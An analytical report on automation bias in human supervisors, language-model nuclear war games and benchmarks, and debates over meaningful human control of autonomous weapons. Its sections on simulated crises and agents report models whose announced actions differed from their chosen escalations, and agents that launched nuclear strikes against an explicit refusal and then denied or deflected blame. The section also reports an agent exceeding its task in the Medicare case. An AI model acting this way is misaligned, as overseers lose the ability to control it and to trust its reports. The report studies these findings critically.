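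In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested how well people monitor instruments when a computer helps them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

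The automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

They did this even though they estimated, on average, that the aid's instructions were right only about 82 percent of the time. The true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a supervisor can doubt a machine in general and still leave the checking to it.

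Students with the aid nevertheless performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. If every mistake were equally serious, the aid would have been worth having. But for a weapon, one wrong attack can matter far more than several slow responses, so a better average does not show that the system is safer.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Operators' statements about how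 they would use a system are therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

Skitka also asked whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In a written exercise, 70 students imagined an aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other. They knew exactly how reliable each source was, and generally followed the more reliable one, with no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow bad advice mainly because they stop looking for other evidence once they have the advice. If so, a display that puts the conflicting evidence next to the advice should help more than one that leaves an operator to search for it.

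But pilots may also believe they have checked when they have not. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots in another simulator study "remembered" seeing warning signs that had not been there. An inquiry that relied on an operator's memory could therefore conclude that the operator had checked evidence that did not exist.

### Experts doing their own work

Many later experiments used people who had no connection with the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) review research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. They argue that using such participants may have exaggerated automation bias. They found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without.

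Five of the studies that found it had recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they are wrong. Two others used people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, on a task unlike their normal work. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none had also tested experts on realistic tasks. (The groups add up to ten, so Ziadeh and Knoche probably counted one study twice.)

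This pattern comes from a small number of studies, none of which tested the explanation directly. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, so difficulty could explain part of the difference. Expertise does not always protect people. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were doing a task close to their own job. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

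Expertise probably helps most when experts have independent evidence to judge. A doctor can examine the patient again, for example, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had no comparable way to check a target.

### Training, explanations and delay

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students. Half the crews had one person and half had two. Some students learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

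Students who received the lesson about the errors followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 percent after the normal training. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member had no significant effect on errors of commission, and nothing reduced errors of omission. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives people a moment to remember their training, while nothing prompts them to check when the machine fails to report an event.

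The second crew member's failure matters because armed forces often require two people to approve a serious action. Both students in a crew were responsible for watching the display, but the second also had to solve multiplication problems. A second officer whose only job was to look for contrary evidence might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this also had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

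The evidence on added explanations is mixed. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, some studies found that people considered a recommendation for longer when also shown evidence against it, while others found that this only gave them more work. Summaries of a model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

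Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's seems more promising. Ziadeh and Knoche report that this can help people rely on the machine more appropriately and decide more accurately. Forced delay has had less testing on its own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared simple explanations with three designs meant to make people think, one of which made them wait for the advice. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them least. A commander facing a missile attack may also have no time for a delay.

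### What the laboratory leaves out

The results vary too much to apply a single error rate to a real command post. If a targeting system were wrong in ten of every 100 proposals, reviewers who behaved like Skitka's students would approve six or seven of the ten errors, while those who behaved like the West Point cadets would approve about one.

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and no participant's answer could kill anyone. Fear might make people more careful, or more likely to accept the first warning they see. The aircraft test allowed only a few seconds for each identification, but the pressure was mild because a wrong answer had no consequences. Identifying an aircraft from three features is also much simpler than judging from a man's phone records whether he is a fighter. And the participants knew that researchers were testing them, which probably made them more alert than they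 would be on an ordinary night shift.

Other features of the aircraft test may make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in service. The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable. Real systems are usually right, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The test took most cadets about 12 minutes, too little time for attention to fade as it did in Mackworth's experiments. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

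People in the test also gave their own answer first, which is one of the more promising remedies. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. Supervising an automatic air defence system is harder still, because the machine will fire unless the supervisor stops it in time. Neither the aircraft test nor Skitka's flights put people in that position, so the results apply more to approving a machine's proposals than to vetoing its actions.

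Armed forces could find out more by slipping deliberately wrong proposals into a reviewer's normal work and counting how many the reviewer approves. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Armed forces would also have to make sure that nobody could fire at a false target, since test data can get into live systems, as it did at NORAD in 1979.

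## Language models in simulated crises

It matters less how often supervisors approve bad advice if the machine rarely gives any. Researchers have tested the advice of large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play national leaders in a crisis. Officials are considering AI for nuclear planning, so a model's tendencies could affect the options a leader sees.

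### How a model plays a head of state

A language model only takes in and produces text, so researchers have to describe the whole crisis in writing. In the prompt, they specify which country the model leads, what forces each side has, what is at stake and how the model should answer. The model picks an action from a fixed menu. A program then works out the consequences, adds them to the text and prompts the model for its next move.

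*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this format. Eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, but didn't show the models the scores. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions for the four models with safety training, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without it. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use similar designs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used six countries, 14 turns and 30 actions to measure legal and moral risks in how models choose targets.

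In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had two models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country has more warheads and a cautious young president. The other has a much larger army and a premier described in the prompt as unpredictable and dramatic.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then announces what it intends to do. It separately chooses what it will actually do, which may differ from what it announced. Neither side sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The models choose from a menu of 30 options.

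| Type of action | Options | Hidden value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 | Send all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| Nuclear threat or limited nuclear strike | 9 | 125 to 950 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
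| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The models receive the descriptions but not the numbers. The program compares the two sides' numbers and, with some adjustments, gives territory to the side that escalated more. A lead of five points wins the game. Each nuclear-level action also has a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the menu, and only the side that took the action is told that the change was an accident.

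### Twenty-one games

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair played six games, and each model also played itself once. According to Payne, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21.

That figure may be too high. It covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including the options at 850 and 950, which only threaten a strategic attack. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike and nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear use was clearly common, but it may not have happened in all 20 games.

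Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser choice. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an attack on cities.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing. The models did choose to return all their forces to the starting position 45 times, which many people would call a withdrawal, although Payne concludes that they never chose accommodation or withdrawal. They never offered anything more, not even a ceasefire or a symbolic gesture of restraint.

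The rules of the game may explain much of this. A side that concedes loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much. The prompts also include a warning that a leader who backs down will lose allies or invite new challenges. Human players given the same rules might also have refused to concede, but the study did not include any for comparison.

Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the 450 level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne suggests that training had made the model restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. One included the sentence "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and a call for decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from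 that of the rest of the scenario. A known last turn also removes a strong reason for restraint, because the game ends before the other side can retaliate and the score does not count the dead.

The models' actions often differed from their announcements. When Claude chose an action with a value above 500, it had announced something milder 60 percent of the time. Payne's game deliberately allows bluffing, so this does not show that Claude would mislead its own side. But a person who monitored only the public announcements would often have been surprised by the attack.

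### The benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with single questions instead of a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the American AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real country to choose one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

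The researchers varied the country, added alarming sentences to some prompts and shuffled the order of the options. They gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 1.9 percent, but also chose no escalation more often than any other model. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

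The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, did so on 42 percent. An officer who consulted such a model once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

Repeating a question is an easy way to expose inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

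The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. They also mention a study by Touchent, which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is hard to explain strategically.

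### Why the two studies differ

The two best-known figures measure different things: Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, and Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 percent is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's study lasted almost 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one nuclear use. The length of the games could therefore explain a large part of the difference, but not all of it.

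Payne's paper has enough detail to compare individual choices roughly. The games included about 616 choices that were followed by another turn. Of these, 268 were at some nuclear level, the lowest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and 28 had a value of 450 or more.

| Share of choices | Payne's games | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or use | About 44% | 8–23% |
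| Nuclear use | About 5%, including threats of a strategic strike | Under 2% |

These percentages for Payne's games leave out the final turns, when nuclear choices were probably more common. If every final choice had been at 450 or above, the 5 percent would rise to about 11 percent. Some related figures in the paper are also slightly inconsistent, so the comparison is only approximate. The models in Payne's games still seem to have been several times as likely to choose a nuclear option, but that gap is much smaller than the one between 95 percent and 2 percent.

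Differences between the models cannot explain all of that gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The proportion of nuclear options on the menu does not explain it either, since it was a third in Payne's study and two-fifths in the benchmark.

Alarming language in the prompts probably explains some of the models' nuclear threats and use. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase for any model was 8.3 points. Payne's scenarios used stronger language throughout, so it may have had a larger effect there.

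Repeated play and scoring seem likely to matter more. In the benchmark, each question starts afresh and no opponent responds. In Payne's games, the models remember earlier moves, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The longer menu in Payne's games also lets a model approach nuclear use in small steps, by deploying weapons, testing one and then targeting the enemy's forces, while the benchmark has no option between threatening nuclear force and using it. Payne's program generally rewards the side that escalates more, whereas the benchmark has no winner.

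Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately. Payne has published his code, so other researchers could replay the same games with a score that rewards a negotiated settlement. If the models then made concessions, that would suggest their earlier refusal was due more to the rules than to the models themselves.

The benchmark cannot test whether models would make concessions, because its mildest option is no escalation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list of options can therefore miss the answer a model would have written itself.

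Neither study tested its scenarios on human players, so neither shows whether the models are more dangerous than people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a US–China war game without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that models in that study could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

### Agents that act without permission

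Payne's models were free to choose any of the listed actions. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would take a catastrophic action without human approval. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as agents, meaning each model carried out a series of actions by itself. In two of the four scenarios, the agent is fighting a war and can launch a nuclear strike. The other two take place in a laboratory.

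Each round, the agent chooses an action and a second model describes what happens next. The researchers designed these descriptions to put the agent under growing pressure. The instructions encourage the agent to ask permission before taking the catastrophic action, but the answer is always no. The simulation ends when the agent takes that action or runs out of rounds.

Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates ranging from 13 to 99 percent of simulations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused in the war scenarios. The models that did act asked first between 0 and 80 percent of the time.

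In the main experiment, the agent had full authority to act and the instructions only encouraged it to ask, so the 13 to 99 percent range does not measure how often agents disobey. In additional tests, the researchers withdrew the agent's authority or had a supervisor explicitly refuse a request. Some agents launched a nuclear strike anyway, which shows that agents can disobey a direct order in a simulation.

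Xu and colleagues also questioned agents that had acted without asking. Some admitted it, but others denied it, gave vague answers or blamed somebody else. In the war scenarios, agents deceived on average about 40 percent of the time when they had been pursuing a gain and 20 percent when they had been trying to avoid a loss. Telling agents never to forget their task made deception 1.4 to 4.6 times as common. If a real agent behaved this way, a commander could not rely on its account of its actions and would need records that the agent could not alter.

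The experiment is artificial in ways that make catastrophic action more likely. The catastrophic option is always available, a person never grants permission, and the situation keeps getting worse. The simulation also stops at the first catastrophic action, so even a small risk in each round adds up. An agent with a 10 percent chance of acting in each round would have a 65 percent chance of doing so within ten rounds. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

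The supervisor's refusal was only text, and the program carried out the strike anyway. An agent could not operate a launch system that required codes held by two officers. Xu and colleagues recommend controls that do not depend on written instructions. Such controls would stop an agent from launching a weapon directly, but it could still give the officers bad advice.

Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning went with lower risk among ordinary models, but with higher risk among models like OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that better reasoning did not reduce the danger, a summary that makes the results seem more uniform than they are.

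AI agents have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. One case, involving Australia's Medicare portal, occurred in June 2026, but the developer did not discover it until August. The case shows that an agent can act outside its task for some time before the people responsible for it find out. After two months, there may still be time to repair a website, but an attack would be long over. The case involved no weapon, and it does not show that an agent could gain access to one or would use it.

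## The argument over meaningful human control

An AI agent that attacks against orders is plainly outside its commander's control, but it is harder to say whether a commander controls a weapon that follows instructions and finds its own target. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for the standard such a weapon should meet. People have argued since 2013 about what it requires and whether it is the right standard.

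### A phrase from 2013

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, when British policy on armed drones was contradictory. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire without asking anyone would be "only a small technical step" and "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that people set some limits on even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of human control excludes very little. The group asked instead for meaningful control over each attack.

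Others often left out the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase could then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses it to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. The difference matters because a crew that can switch a ship's gun on and off controls the gun, but may not control any particular shot.

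Article 36 (2016) later set out four elements of meaningful control:

- The technology is predictable and reliable, and its users can understand how it works.
- Those users have accurate information about the purpose of the attack, what the weapon will treat as a target, how it will apply force, and who and what is in the area.
- A person makes a timely decision to attack and, if the weapon operates for long, can still intervene.
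- Commanders answer for the result, and so do the people who build and maintain the weapon or supply the information.

Limits on area and duration follow from the need for information. Article 36 accepts that no commander knows everything about a target area, but argues that in settings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer mission always means less control. During a longer mission, people may enter the area or the commander's aims may change. The setting also matters, since a large stretch of open sea can be easier to understand than a small area on land.

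The group also says that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control. By that standard, the 20-second human approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza would not count as control.

### A drone with an hour to hunt

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search ten square kilometres of countryside for an hour and destroy any army truck it finds. He has studied recent pictures of the area, but he will not see the truck before the drone attacks it. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be 50 kilometres away when the drone takes off and still reach the area within the hour. If the mission lasted five minutes, he would need to know only about traffic within about four kilometres.

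A rule that a person must approve each shot would forbid this mission. Article 36's standard is harder to apply because it concerns attacks, and one attack can include several strikes on several objects. If the drone carries two bombs and drops both on trucks parked together, that could be one attack. If it hits one truck after five minutes and an unrelated one after fifty, it has probably carried out two attacks under one authorisation. Article 36 argues that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a person making a new legal judgement. The group fears that armed forces will stretch the meaning of "an attack" until a commander can approve a whole operation at once.

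Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". A commander could do that reasoning before launching a drone, but only if he knows enough about what it will find.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account, building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that, under this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone walking towards a road will normally stop if a car is coming. A sleepwalker may take the same steps but would not stop for the car, and so lacks this kind of control.

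Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory to systems made up of people and machines, and proposed two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If there is a strong reason not to attack, it holds its fire.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

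Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. Tracking also depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different, so hitting the right truck by luck does not satisfy it. The table shows how both conditions apply to four versions of the drone's mission.

| Version of the mission | Does a person approve each shot? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
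| A trained commander sends a well-tested drone over closed desert where only army trucks drive | No | Probably met | Met |
| He sends the same drone over a farm road, knowing that it cannot tell army trucks from farm lorries | No | Not met | Met |
| Over the farm road, an operator approves each shot within seconds, unaware that the software confuses the two | Yes | Not met | Not met by the operator |
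| The drone reliably spares civilian vehicles, but the unit received it yesterday and nobody there knows how it works | No | Met | Doubtful |

The simplest rule, which requires a person to approve each shot, can allow a badly controlled attack and forbid a fairly well-controlled one. The operator who approves each shot over the farm road follows this rule but has no real control. A commander who chooses closed desert and doesn't approve each shot breaks it, yet his attack is more likely to follow his reasons.

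Tracing alone is not enough either. The commander who knowingly sends the drone over the farm road is fully to blame if it kills a farmer, but being able to blame him does not protect the farmer. In the last version, an engineer may understand the software while the commander understands the area. Article 36 would probably object to that split, because it says knowledge of the purpose, the weapon and the setting must be combined before anyone can make an informed judgement.

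It is difficult to judge whether the desert mission meets the tracking condition. The drone would not recognise an ambulance that strayed into the closed area, or a driver who wanted to surrender. The mission might still meet the condition if such events were unlikely enough, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account sets no threshold. It also does not specify which reasons are relevant when the commander's wish to destroy a truck conflicts with the law's protection of its driver. The two conditions explain well what can be missing when a person formally approves an attack, but they do not give an officer a rule to apply.

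### Who answers for a mistake?

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that there may be no such person when an autonomous weapon kills. He considered the programmers, the commander and the machine itself. In his view, blaming the programmers would be unfair because they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and they cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because he could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Writers now usually call this problem the responsibility gap.

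The usual reply is that commanders already answer for acts they did not commit themselves. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adds that a series of human decisions always leads up to the use of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

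Command responsibility does not fit the case well, because it concerns crimes that people commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime. A court would more likely judge the commander's own decision to launch. That approach works in the farm road case, where he knew the risk, but less well if the software fails in a way that neither he nor its testers could have foreseen. His government may then owe compensation, but perhaps no individual is guilty.

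The same is true when an ordinary missile's guidance fails, so autonomy does not create the gap, but it could widen the gap because more of the attack depends on software that the commander cannot inspect. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown had a chain of responsibility, but that did not settle whether the tactical director deserved the blame.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told a UN meeting in March 2026 that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of how a system functions is a key part of that control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). This is more convincing than relying on the chain of command alone, because blaming an officer who was named responsible in advance is fair only if he had the knowledge and the means to prevent the mistake.

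### The dignity objection

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if responsibility were clear and the machines made no mistakes. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quotes Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, as saying that giving a machine the power to decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line". On this view, a person deciding whether to kill can recognise the victim as a human being and hesitate, while software treats the victim as an object because it only matches sensor data to a profile.

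Many deaths in war already happen without that recognition. Artillery crews seldom see the people they kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. A soldier who kills out of hatred sees his victim but hardly respects him. A defender of the objection can answer that an artillery crew has at least decided to fire at a particular place. But the drone's commander has also made a decision about the trucks in his area, so the difference is one of degree.

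The dignity objection is most persuasive against weapons that pick out individual people by their appearance or behaviour, and has little force against a weapon that shoots down missiles. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, refusing to use them on these grounds would mean accepting more civilian deaths.

### Could a machine follow the law better than a soldier?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it could combine data from more sensors than a soldier can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the rules and blocks any that break them. As evidence of how badly people can behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which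 fewer than half agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

Human Rights Watch (2012), with a Harvard law clinic, took the opposite view, that fully autonomous weapons would be inconsistent with the law of war. Part of this disagreement is about what machines can do. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Even the British ministry, in the doctrine note where it called a self-firing drone potentially legal, said both rules need sophisticated judgement. It thought some autonomy was probably already possible where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around, but would be of little use in cities. There is no good public comparison of the error rates of soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same conditions, so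 Arkin's claim remains a prediction.

Article 36 makes a different objection, which does not depend on how well the machine performs. The law has no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive and leaves that judgement to people. Its authority comes from people who choose to comply although they are free to break it. In the group's view, a weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process whose effects the commander has to assess, not applying the law.

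This is a good reply to the British doctrine, which imagined software assessing the legal principles in place of a person, but a weaker reply to Arkin. A commander could assess the attack himself and then choose the more accurate machine to carry it out. Civilians would benefit from that accuracy no matter who had applied the law.

Arkin's governor does not require an autonomous weapon either. Software that can only block attacks could check the targets that people choose, and might have saved Iran Air Flight 655. It would sometimes stop a lawful attack, which could leave a ship undefended against a real missile, but its errors would not by themselves create new targets.

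### Vague words and rival standards

American officials have criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments decide what control must include. In a later paper on evaluating human control, the group called the phrase a "placeholder".

The definitions have more in common than the criticism suggests. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on two earlier studies, list four elements that existing definitions share: trained and informed operators, time and means to intervene, thorough testing, and accountability. These are close to Article 36's four. How much of each is enough is still an open question. Two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and disagree about whether an hour is too long for a weapon to operate over ten square kilometres.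 As a placeholder, the term may help diplomats start a discussion, but a commander cannot use it to decide whether to launch.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is no more precise, and it requires judgment rather than control. A commander who considers the law and the area before he launches the drone has exercised judgment, even if he cannot call it back. Article 36 would also want him to be able to intervene if the drone operated for long. The American wording suits missile defences that must fire within seconds, but it is easier to satisfy than a control standard with a single decision made long before the attack.

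Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that human control requires a person to be able to intervene, which jamming may prevent, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive to armies. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would take the subordinate's place. Kate Devitt had already used the term in 2023 for a system of instructions written in advance, like the directives patients write about their future medical care.

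Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to contact him if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, so it takes the detour without permission. He learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

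This may be sensible initiative for an ambulance. If the hunting drone behaved the same way, it might follow a truck out of its area while the link was down, because the commander's purpose was to destroy trucks, and attack it in a village he had never checked. Approval afterwards could not undo the attack. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that a commander's intent and a subordinate's initiative apply only in part. Their standard describes well what a commander should do before a mission, but the vehicle in their example relaxed one of its own limits. For weapons, the standard would also need limits that the machine can never relax on its own.

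### Public conscience and the Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on land warfare. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience still protect people in war where treaties contain no specific rule. Campaigners argue that if the public finds autonomous weapons abhorrent, that has legal weight. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. Either way, campaigners need evidence of what the public thinks.

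About six in ten people across more than two dozen countries opposed autonomous weapons in surveys that Ipsos, a polling company, conducted for the campaign against them. But Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they read that other countries were developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Between January and March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults for the study, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and region, and rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

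| Use of AI | Lowest country average | Average of the nine countries | Highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.27 | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 (UK) | 5.15 | 5.47 (China) |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 (UK) | 5.10 | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 (UK) | 5.05 | 5.41 (China) |
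| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 (UK) | 4.92 | 5.40 (China) |
| A defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" | 3.89 (UK) | 4.51 | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

In every country, people rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. They also rated the three lethal uses (at the bottom of the table) lower on average than the three non-lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell by about 0.1 points between identifying targets and suggesting attacks, and by about 0.4 when the machine attacked by itself. But the six uses differ in more than lethality and automation, so these gaps do not measure the effect of automation alone.

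People can dislike one use more than others without rejecting it. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. Only the British average for the autonomous lethal system was below 4, and the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Yet the same people strongly agreed that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a person is in control. Country averages ran from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, again out of 7. Wording probably explains much of the contradiction. The autonomous system in the survey was a *defence* system that destroyed *enemy units* on a *battlefield*, and the question did not mention civilians or mistakes. People also tend to agree with survey statements. Some respondents may have assumed that soldiers who switch on a defence system are controlling it.

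The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" and rated none of the six uses ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. These respondents tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle, so the averages may overstate public acceptance. The survey also left out people without internet access and several countries with direct experience of these weapons, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

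Belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the autonomous lethal system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to such weapons predicted rejection of it. Many answers may therefore reflect a general liking for technology rather than the considered moral judgement meant by "conscience".

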